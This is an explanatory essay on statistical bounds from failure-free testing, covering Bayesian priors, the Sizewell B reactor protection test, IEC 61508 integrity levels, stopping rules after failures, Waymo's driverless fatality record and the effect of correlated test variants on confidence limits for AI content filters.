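Each clean demand adds 1 to b, so a prior with a large b has the same effect as many clean demands observed before the test. For example, an analyst who started with the uniform prior and saw 98 clean demands would arrive at Beta(1,99), which has a mean of 1 in 100. An analyst who chooses Beta(1,99) as the prior is in effect claiming 98 clean demands that were never run.

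The choice of prior makes almost no difference in a long test. After 10,000 clean demands, Beta(1,99) becomes Beta(1, 10,099), and the 95% upper limit is still 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ after rounding. In a short test, the limit depends almost entirely on the prior. After ten clean demands, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 24%, while Beta(1,99) gives 2.7%, only slightly below the 3.0% it gives with no demands at all.

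A stronger prior can have the same effect on a long test. An analyst who is confident in the developers might choose Beta(1, 9,999), which has a mean of 10⁻⁴ before the first test. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. That is half the limit from a uniform prior, and it depends on 9,998 imaginary clean demands as well as the 10,000 simulated ones. It is reasonable to ask how many demands an informative prior is worth and what evidence supports them.

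Chu and colleagues require a to be greater than zero because with a = 0 the prior is not a probability distribution. It rises so steeply towards p = 0 that the area under it is infinite. One failure would fix this by raising a to 1, but failure-free demands change only b, so the area stays infinite however many there are. The formula for the mean then gives 0, the estimate the method was meant to avoid, and the analyst cannot calculate an upper limit.

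A very small value of a is permitted but no more useful. Beta(0.01, 1) gives a 91% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ before any testing. After 10,000 clean tests, its mean is one in a million, a hundred times lower than with the uniform prior. An analyst could make the controller look as reliable as desired by choosing a small enough a, and a clean record would never contradict the choice.

### Which prior suits a record with no failures

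With a fair number of failures, the choice between the standard priors hardly matters. If the 45 late trips count as failures, the uniform prior gives a mean of 46.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the Jeffreys prior 45.5 × 10⁻⁴. With no failures, the two means differ by a factor of two, because the numerator of each comes entirely from the prior. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) likewise finds that even a few failures make the result much less sensitive to the details of the prior.

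Statisticians and engineers have proposed priors for this case for decades. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived formulas that combine test results with prior assumptions about a piece of software's failure probability. They thought the method particularly suitable for software on which lives depend. An analyst can also use the formulas to adjust the estimate if the assumed mix of demands changes, which would be useful for the Idaho test because it relies heavily on a risk model.

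Breitung and Maes prefer the uniform prior because, on average, its intervals contain the true value as often as they should and are the shortest. But these averages give equal weight to every pfd from 0 to 1, which already assumes the uniform prior. Safeguards with a pfd below 10⁻⁴ get one ten-thousandth of the weight, so a method could do badly for all of them and still have an excellent average.

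Their preferred estimate, 1/(n + 2), is also very close to the 1/(n + 1) that they criticise for treating a clean record almost like a record with one failure. They can fairly reply that after one failure the uniform prior would have given 2/(n + 2), which is twice as high, so the method distinguishes the two records as long as the analyst uses it for both.

Quigley and Revie object that the uniform prior is too pessimistic for rare events because it pulls the estimate towards the prior's mean of one half. Their alternative estimate, 1/(2.5n), gives 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the reactor test, slightly below the Jeffreys mean. The uniform prior does have this pull, but after 10,000 tests the effect is small in absolute terms. All of these best guesses lie between 0.4 and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, a much narrower range than the one produced by disagreement about the late trips.

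The upper limits matter more, since people base safety claims on them. A controller with a pfd of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, the Jeffreys limit, would pass 10,000 tests without a failure about 15% of the time. A controller at the surgeons' exact bound would do so only 5% of the time. The Jeffreys limit is lower because its prior gave more weight to very small values before any testing, so the test results don't justify the difference. For a safety claim with no other evidence behind it, I think the uniform prior is the better default, because its limit is practically the same as the exact bound, which a sceptic who rejects priors would use.

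Any other evidence should go into the prior, as Winkler and colleagues recommend. Atwood and Vaurio call the noninformative priors, including the Jeffreys prior, pessimistic, and say that using data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results.

Shultis, Tillman and colleagues (1979) presented an early method for doing this in *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data*, using failure records of emergency diesel engines at US nuclear plants. They assumed that failure probabilities varied between engines according to a beta distribution, which they estimated from the records. An engineer can then use that distribution as the prior for another engine of the same kind. Their simulations, for example, used Beta(1.2, 23), which has a mean of 5%. If real engines followed it, an engine with ten starts and no failures would have an estimated pfd of 3.5%, compared with 8.3% under the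 uniform prior.

Shultis and colleagues point out that this makes the prior depend on data instead of subjective judgement, but someone still has to judge which engines are similar enough to include. They grouped the engines in different ways, by manufacturer and by number of starts. Comparable systems are harder to identify for a loop controller with its own software. A record of other reactor software would be relevant only if the developers made and checked it in much the same way.

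When there are no comparable systems, the prior has to come from expert judgement. Quigley and Revie see two difficulties with this. Few people can say meaningfully whether they expect one failure in 10,000 demands or one in 100,000. The experts also have to state their prior before they know the record, or the update would count the same evidence twice. A team choosing between standard priors has to do so before seeing the record too. If the team had switched from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior after seeing 10,000 clean tests, they could have reported half the pfd without running another test.

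## A reactor protection system: planning a failure-free test

Chu and colleagues chose the length of their test so that the posterior mean would meet the target. A regulator who wants the upper limit to meet it has to plan a longer test, and must also decide what happens if the system fails partway through. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) works through both problems for a real software-based system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had offered to show the regulator statistically that the system's pfd was no higher than 10⁻³. This target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple secondary protection system that used no software.

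A demand was a set of sensor readings that required a shutdown. The utility's simulator could generate demands with the same frequencies as in real operation, and the parties accepted that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly to each one. The system had to handle 5,000 of these demands without a failure.

Littlewood and Wright do not name the plant, but it was very probably Sizewell B in England. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the primary protection system there was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The design also matches, since a minister said in 1991 that the plant would have a computer-based primary system and a secondary system of another kind (UK Parliament, *Sizewell B*). Littlewood and Wright describe the test as voluntary and separate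 from licensing, but Bishop and Povyakalo say it was part of a programme that the regulator required.

### How many demands a target requires

The surgeons knew n and calculated the limit. To plan a test, an analyst chooses the limit p₀ first and solves (1 − p₀)ⁿ = α for n:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 0.001 at 99% confidence, this is −4.6052 / −0.0010005, or 4,602.9, so the test needs 4,603 demands without a failure. The table gives the number for other targets.

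| Upper limit on the pfd | Level in IEC 61508 | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more demands, and lowering the limit on the probability of failure by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

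The second column gives the *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from IEC 61508. Engineers analyse a hazard, decide how much a safeguard must reduce the risk, and assign the safeguard a matching level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the SIL as a measure of safety performance in terms of the pfd. For safeguards in continuous operation, the standard instead limits failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4 (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*).

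The second edition of the standard, from 2010, is the current one. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the vote on a third edition. That edition should be available in early 2027 (61508 Association, *Standards Development*). The draft still has a table of target pfds for low-demand safeguards (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025).

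A long enough failure-free record does not by itself qualify software for a safety integrity level (SIL). Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors about developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and declare their software good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. They say this generally won't work because the record does not meet the assumptions behind the formula. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions stated in the standard, one of which is that there are more than 100 test cases. The 29 or 44 demands in the first row of the table would therefore be too few under the standard, even though the arithmetic is correct.

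Ladkin and Littlewood also find a gap in the standard. The standard sets a reliability target for each safety function, and the software that carries out the function inherits that target. But the standard recommends methods for developing the software without requiring anyone to show that the software meets the target. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has shown this adequately.

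AI safeguards usually have no numerical target. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks verifiable thresholds like the one in aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in 10⁹ hours. It takes aviation as proof that such thresholds are possible for very complex systems. IEC 61508 says little about AI. Braband and Schäbe (2020) explain in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that, for SIL 2 and above, the standard's second edition advises against using AI to correct faults in a control system. They argue that this rule does not cover an AI model that performs the safety function itself, and that such a model could have a SIL like any other system if assessors allowed for its error rate.

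Tests for the middle rows of the table are affordable in the nuclear industry. Walker (2024), in *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing*, describes one at the British power company EDF Energy that supported a pfd better than 10⁻². The testing cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six. *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, reports that EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and perhaps 50,000 on a simulator for a newer reactor design. These numbers are slightly higher than the table requires for 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

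### Testing one component at a time

At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, a newer British plant, engineers could get the hardware of only one component for testing. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore worked out what failure-free tests of separate components show about the whole system.

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown programs, written differently, and the safeguard fails only if both fail on the same demand. Engineers test each program on 2,302 separately drawn demands and see no failures, which gives a 99% upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³ on each program's pfd. Different programs often fail on similar inputs, for example because both teams worked from the same mistaken specification. The engineers therefore can't assume that the programs fail independently, which they would need to do to multiply the two limits and get 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the chance of both failing.

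In the worst case, the two programs fail on exactly the same demands. If these make up a share q of all demands, each of the 4,604 tests had a probability q of producing a failure, and the chance of a failure-free record is (1 − q)^4,604. The limit for the whole system is 10⁻³, the same as if the engineers had tested the two programs together on 4,604 demands. This is 250 times the product of the two programs' limits, but it doesn't assume that the programs fail independently. If either program could disable the safeguard by failing alone, only the tests of the less-tested program would count.

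### The chance of passing

A system with a true pfd of p has a (1 − p)^4,603 chance of passing the 4,603-demand test. If p is 10⁻³ or more, that chance is at most 1%. The test therefore protects the regulator, but not the utility, whose system may meet the target and still fail.

| True pfd | Chance of passing 4,603 demands |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.01% |
| 10⁻³ | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
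| 10⁻⁵ | 95.5% |

A system with half the permitted pfd will fail the test nine times out of ten. A system needs a pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times better than the target, to have an even chance of passing, and a pfd about 44 times better than the target to have a 90% chance. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a system misses the target, and a developer should not expect to pass unless there is good reason to think the system is much better than required.

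A longer test that tolerates some failures would be less likely to reject a good system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing the number of tests to limit both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. Its example of a good system is one whose expected failure probability is about half the limit. With a limit of 10⁻³, a 1% risk of passing a bad system and a 10% risk of rejecting the good one, the usual formula gives about 42,000 demands. The test would allow up to 27 failures, so the good system would still pass with its expected 21 or so.

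Littlewood and Wright would not accept such a result for a reactor. Each failure reveals a fault in the software, and they hold that no one should license a safety-critical system with a known fault, even if its pfd meets the target. The test must therefore be failure-free, and the utility has to accept the higher risk of failing it.

### Repeating the test until the system passes

A utility whose system fails the test might ask to repeat it. If it can repeat the test as often as it likes, any system that sometimes works will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything.

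Suppose the true pfd is 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 50% above the target. Each attempt at 4,603 failure-free demands then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If engineers start again after every failure, they will need about 670,000 demands on average to complete a failure-free run. That is impractical on a reactor simulator, but a program that handles one demand a second would finish in about eight days. The full record would contain about 1,000 failures and give an estimated pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻³. If the engineers reported only the last 4,603 demands, they could claim 99% confidence in a limit that the system does not meet.

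A few extra attempts also weaken the evidence. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is almost 10%, compared with 1% for a single attempt. Anyone who sees a clean test result should ask how many attempts came before it and what happened in them.

### What one failure costs

A statistician could allow for one failure by extending the test. With a pfd of p, the chance of at most one failure in N demands is

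(1 − p)^N + N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

If the probability of failure per demand is 10⁻³, the probability of seeing at most one failure in N demands falls to 1% when N reaches 6,636. A system with one failure in 6,636 demands therefore has the same 99% upper confidence limit on its failure probability as a system with none in 4,603.

In practice, the utility has to stop and repair the software, which raises the question of how long the next test should be. The regulator in Littlewood and Wright's case wanted to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Bishop and Povyakalo still describe this as the normal procedure for nuclear protection software. Repeating the test seems cautious, because the utility gets no credit for the clean demands before the failure.

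Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure. If a system fails on its tenth demand, the regulator has reason to expect more failures, because the developers may have worked carelessly or the design may be too complex. A test that was long enough for a system with no record may be too short for one that has already failed.

They propose a Bayesian rule in which the regulator counts every demand, including those before a failure. With the uniform prior, a system without failures needs 4,602 demands to have a 99% probability of a pfd below 10⁻³. The exact method always requires one more demand, however many failures there are. The total rises to 6,635 demands for a system with one failure, 8,402 with two, and 10,041 with three. The regulator subtracts the demands already completed from the total to find the length of the next test.

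| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 (the last of the test) | 2,033 |

After a failure on demand 1,000, the next test is over 1,000 demands longer than the original one. The two tests are equally long if the failure comes on demand 2,033, and the next test is shorter if it comes later. After a failure on demand 1,200, the software needs 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 further demands (the preprint gives 5,335, a subtraction error). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has completed 3,700 demands and needs another 4,702 to reach 8,402.

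Under this rule, a bad system may never pass. In Littlewood and Wright's figures, which cover up to nine failures, each failure adds roughly 1,400 to 2,000 demands to the required total. A system that keeps completing fewer demands between failures than each failure adds gets further from passing.

In the reactor case, engineers drew all the demands at random beforehand but found it convenient to run them in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. The first failure in a batch might not be the first in the random order, so they could not stop there and had to complete the whole test. The rule still works because it depends only on the total numbers of demands and failures. One failure anywhere in the 4,602 demands would require 2,033 more demands, and another failure among those would require a further 1,767.

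### Credit for a repair

The utility could complain that this rule is too harsh because the calculation assumes that the repair leaves the software's pfd unchanged. Engineers have removed the fault that caused the failure, so the repaired software should be better than the version that failed.

Littlewood and Wright reply that nobody knows how much the repair improves the software. A failure on demand 1,000 could come from a single fault that affects 1 demand in 1,000, and removing it would then make the software perfect. It could also come from one of a hundred faults that each affect 1 demand in 100,000, and the repair would then lower the pfd only from 10⁻³ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. The limited evidence they cite suggests that the effects of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. They therefore give no credit for the repair.

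A repair can also make the software worse by introducing a new fault, which could raise the pfd by any amount. The regulator treated repaired software as new for this reason. A repair that merely fails to remove the original fault is less dangerous, and engineers will probably notice it when they rerun earlier tests, a practice known as *regression testing*. IEC has added requirements on this practice to the third edition of its standard.

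Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule does not allow for this, and the omission matters most when the first failure comes late. After a failure on demand 4,602, the rule requires only 2,033 further demands. These would be the only direct evidence about the repaired version, and they give a 99% limit of 2.3 × 10⁻³, more than twice the target. A regulator who worries about both early failures and bad repairs could require the longer of the rule's test and the original test. That would mean 5,635 further demands after a failure on demand 1,000, and about 4,600 after a failure on demand 4,602.

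A model of the repair itself would be better than this kind of workaround, but Littlewood and Wright did not think one would be easy to build. Salako and Zhao mention a 2020 analysis of a related case, in which a system replaces an older one in the same setting and the assessor has to decide how much of the evidence about the old system carries over to the new one.

### Predicting the next demands

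Littlewood and Wright have a more basic objection to testing against a limit on the pfd. A reactor's operator wants to know how likely the protection system is to work throughout its life. The operator cannot work this out from a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³, because that leaves a 1% probability that the pfd is between 10⁻³ and 1.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system is perfect and 1% sure that it never works. The statement about the limit is true for this assessor, but the chance of a failure on the next demand is 1%, ten times the target. A failure-free test would rule out a system that never works, but someone who is told only the limit still cannot tell how bad the remaining possibilities are.

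Littlewood and Wright therefore prefer to set a target for future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the chance of m more clean demands after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The formula follows from a thought experiment in which the pfd is drawn at random between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes. Another number is drawn the same way for each demand, and the demand fails if its number is below the pfd. All n demands are clean exactly when the pfd is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance that all n + m demands are clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the formula.

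After 4,602 clean demands, the predictions are as follows.

| Future demands | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% |
| 46 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 4,602 | 50% |

The last row holds for a failure-free record of any length. With a uniform prior, the chance of a second run of the same length without a failure is about one half.

Whether such a record is good enough depends on how often the safeguard has to act. A reactor protection system and an AI filter with this record would have the same limit on the pfd. If the reactor had one demand a year, its protection system would have a 99.1% chance of handling all 40 demands in 40 years. If the filter received 1,000 forbidden requests a day, it would face another 4,602 in less than five days and have only an even chance of stopping them all.

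A failure adds more testing when the target is a prediction than when it is a limit on the pfd. Restoring a 99% chance of 46 clean demands after one failure takes 9,229 demands in total, compared with 6,635 for the limit. One failure doubles the mean pfd, so it takes about twice as many demands to bring the mean back down, whereas the 99% limit rises by only about 44%. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test has to be slightly longer than the first, at 4,627 demands. Littlewood and Wright consider this an advantage, because a failure then always makes the next test harder.

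The choice of prior affects these predictions more than it affects the limits. With the Jeffreys prior, a system that has met 4,602 demands without failure has about a 71% chance of meeting another 4,602 without failure, instead of 50%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* offers a way to avoid choosing a single prior. The assessor considers a collection of priors and uses the lowest chance of failure-free operation that any of them gives. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure before the test that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and have no other opinion about it. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the lowest chance of another 1,000 without one is about 90%. The prior that gives this result puts the remaining 10% on a pfd of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A system with that pfd would fail fairly often in use but still have a one in four chance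 of passing the test. The 90% is higher than the 82% from the uniform prior because the assessor was already fairly confident in the system before the test.

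## Driverless miles without a death: bounds when only exposure is known

In the reactor tests, engineers generated every demand, so they knew how many there were. Nobody can count the demands on a driverless car this way, because dangerous situations arise unpredictably and observers may disagree about which ones were dangerous. A company does know how far its cars have driven. Distance is a measure of *exposure*, meaning the time, distance or traffic over which failures could have occurred. A clean record over a known exposure gives an upper limit on a failure rate, such as fatal crashes per mile, but not on the pfd.

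In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Google's self-driving car project, later Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of driving that far without one.

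### Deriving the Poisson bound

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial, which a car passes if nobody dies, so the binomial formula applies as it did to operations. But the mile is an arbitrary choice, since they could have used kilometres or metres. The *Poisson* model avoids this choice by dividing the road into shorter and shorter pieces.

Let λ be the rate of fatal crashes per mile and T the total distance. Divide T into n equal pieces, each so short that it is very unlikely to contain two crashes. The chance of a crash in any one piece is λT/n, so the chance of no crash in all n pieces is

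(1 − λT/n)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

λ = 3.00/T

This is the rule of three with exposure T in place of the number of demands n. The bound 3.00/T is exact apart from rounding, while 3/n is an approximation.

As with the urn, the rate must stay constant and events must be independent. Three deaths in the same crash are not independent, so analysts should count fatal crashes, not deaths.

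### Why 275 million miles

Solving the formula for T gives the death-free distance needed to demonstrate a target rate. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, the latest full year. This rate lowers the requirement slightly, to 272 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, it would have been 252 million.

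Driving these distances without a death would only show that the rate is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

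### Waymo's first 270 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in the Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco metropolitan areas. If none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate. This would not refute Kalra and Paddock's claim about testing before release, because Waymo drove those miles while already running a taxi service. The total also combines miles driven by several software versions.

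The record through 2024 appears to be free of deaths. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of highly automated cars and found no fatal crash at any company between July 2021 and December 2024. They assumed that no company had left one unreported, since the news media would have covered any fatal crash.

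Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period without a death, which gives an upper limit of 6.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Cars with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that Waymo's rate was lower. The evidence on crashes in general was much stronger, because there were 64 crashes, at a rate 68% below the human one.

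For other companies, a count of zero gives no limit at all. Teoh and colleagues note that they publish little or no mileage.

The local human rate is twice the national one partly because the two count different things. The national figure counts deaths, while the local figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. The local figure is the better comparison for a company that counts every crash involving one of its cars. The company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to match it. Waymo also advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

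### Whether the record is still free of deaths

If the definition includes any death in a crash involving a Waymo car, the company's record is no longer failure-free. The 270 million miles include a crash in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, in which a speeding car hit stopped vehicles, including an empty driverless Waymo, and a person in another car died.

CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas, who then hit a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane and died. This death does not belong in a calculation with the 270 million miles, because the events and the exposure have to cover the same places and dates, and those miles end in June and exclude Dallas.

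It is harder to tell whether the San Francisco crash was the only fatal one within the 270 million miles. Waymo includes fatal crashes in a category called "serious injury or worse" and does not report them separately, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. After 220.6 million miles, to the end of March 2026, it reported 47 fewer crashes in this category than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply three crashes, and the 95% reduction it reports to the end of June also fits a total of about three. The San Francisco crash should be one of them. Either or both of the other two could also have been fatal, and Waymo may have left out others for which it could not obtain a police report.

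The formula needs a small change to allow for a fatal crash. The chance of at most one event is

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT)

This equals 5% when λT is 4.74, so the upper limit after one event is 4.74/T. The table gives the limits for 270 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on the rate | Limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/T | 1.11 |
| 1 | 4.74/T | 1.76 |
| 2 | 6.30/T | 2.33 |
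| 3 | 7.75/T | 2.87 |

If the San Francisco crash was the only fatal one, the limit is 1.76, which is below the local human rate of 2.2. With two or three fatal crashes, the limit is above that rate, and Waymo could not claim with 95% confidence to be involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The comparison is rough, because the human rate comes from 2021 to 2024 and Waymo has since expanded. A single fatal crash also raises the distance needed to match the national rate from 272 to 431 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so the extra distance would take about ten months at that pace.

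### Counting only deaths that were the car's fault

A narrower definition would exclude crashes in which the driverless car did nothing wrong. No deaths of any kind were reported up to the end of 2024, so the record to that point is also free of deaths under this definition. The San Francisco death in January 2025 would probably be excluded, because a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo. For other crashes since 2024, Waymo does not publish who was at fault, which it calls a legal question, so its data cannot show whether its cars have been at fault in any deaths since then.

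Other drivers seem to cause most of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Anyone who counts only at-fault deaths has to compare the result with a human rate that also counts only at-fault deaths. The national rate of 1.10 includes every death, so using it would leave out deaths that were someone else's fault for Waymo's cars but not for human drivers.

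A count based on involvement can also miss crashes that a driverless car helped cause. In October 2025, a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near San Francisco and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. When Waymo compares itself with human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If the SUV did not touch the Waymo, this crash would have been left out even if someone had died.

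### Zero serious crashes in three cities

Crashes that cause serious injury are more common than fatal ones, so a company can learn about them from fewer miles. Three such crashes in 220.6 million miles give an upper limit of 0.035 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human benchmark of 0.23. This is strong evidence about serious crashes but only indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo points out that a technology could in principle cause few serious injuries and many deaths.

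In three of its five areas, Waymo had no crashes in this category and reports a 100% reduction for each. The upper limits show that there is much more evidence for this figure in some of the three areas than in others.

| Area | Driverless miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Chance of no such crash at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
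| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 | 29% |

The limit is well below the human benchmark in Los Angeles but more than twice the benchmark in Atlanta, so the Atlanta record alone does not show that Waymo's cars are safer there.

### Converting a failure rate into a pfd

The number of crashes per mile depends both on how often a car meets a dangerous situation and on how often it handles one badly. An AI filter presents the same problem if its operator logs the hours it runs but not the forbidden requests it receives. If d is the average number of demands per hour and p is the pfd, the rate of failures per hour is

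λ = d × p

A record of T hours without a failure limits only this product, to 3.00/T. Dividing by the demand rate gives the limit on the pfd:

p = 3.00/(d × T)

Suppose a filter has run for 10,000 hours without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.0003 per hour, but the upper limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on how often people send forbidden requests.

| Average demand rate | Expected demands in 10,000 hours | 95% upper limit on the pfd |
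|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 hours | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 per 100 hours | 100 | 3% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 10 | 30% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 | no limit |

In the last row, the formula gives 300%, which sets no limit because a pfd can't exceed 100%. If requests arrive at random and only one forbidden request is expected, there is a 37% chance that none arrived, so a filter that blocks nothing would have a clean record 37% of the time. Uncertainty about the number of demands also explains why the third row gives 30%, while exactly ten operations without a complication gave 25.9%.

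An operator who only wants to know how often the filter will fail in the same setting does not need the pfd. A limit of 0.0003 failures per hour is about 2.6 a year, and it holds without knowing the demand rate as long as that rate doesn't change. Suppose the operator moves the filter from a homework app with one forbidden request per 1,000 hours to a public chatbot with ten per hour. The pfd could be as high as 30%, so the filter could fail three times an hour, 10,000 times the old limit.

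To estimate the demand rate, the operator could have people read the traffic from a random sample of hours. If they find 10 forbidden requests in 1,000 hours, the best estimate is one per 100 hours, which would give a pfd limit of 3%. But 10 is a small count, so the true rate could be lower. Its 95% lower limit is 5.4 per 1,000 hours, which raises the pfd limit to 5.5%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the result has at least 90% confidence, not 95%. The readers have to search all the traffic in their sample, including messages that the filter let through, because if they read only blocked messages they would miss the demands on which the filter failed.

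## Software tests that are related, or unlike real use

The formula for the limit assumes that the demands are counted exactly, are independent, and have the same mix as future use. Tests of an AI filter often meet neither of the last two conditions, because testers produce many of the tests by rewording a few originals and have to guess what people will ask later.

Suppose testers write 50 templates, each disguising a forbidden request in a different way, such as a scene from a novel or a question from a worried parent. They make 20 variants of each by changing the names, places and wording, and the filter blocks all 1,000 requests. If the tests are independent, the 95% upper limit on the pfd is 0.3%. But a filter that blocks one version of the novel scene will probably block most of the others, so the later variants add less evidence than the first.

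### How many tests a group of variants is worth

If the variants of a template always had the same result, testers would learn as much from one variant as from 20. The record would then count as only 50 tests, and the limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey many patients from a few practices. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, the effective sample size ranges from close to the number of patients, when their characteristics are unrelated to their practice, to close to the number of practices, when patients in the same practice are very alike.

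Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent variants and 1 for variants that always give the same result. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a variant fails if another variant of the same template has failed.

The usual correction comes from the precision of an average. With n independent tests, the observed failure rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the tests come in groups of m, each test also shares some of its variation with the m − 1 others in its group, and the variance becomes

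p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally precisely:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the filter with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 tests give about as much information as 95 independent tests. The exact formula with n = 95 gives a limit of 3.1%, about ten times the limit for 1,000 independent tests.

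| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Writing more variants of each template hardly helps. If the testers added 1,000 tests by writing 40 variants of each template instead of 20, the effective number would rise only from 95 to 98 at ρ = 0.5. If they used those 1,000 tests for 50 new templates with 20 variants each, it would double to 190.

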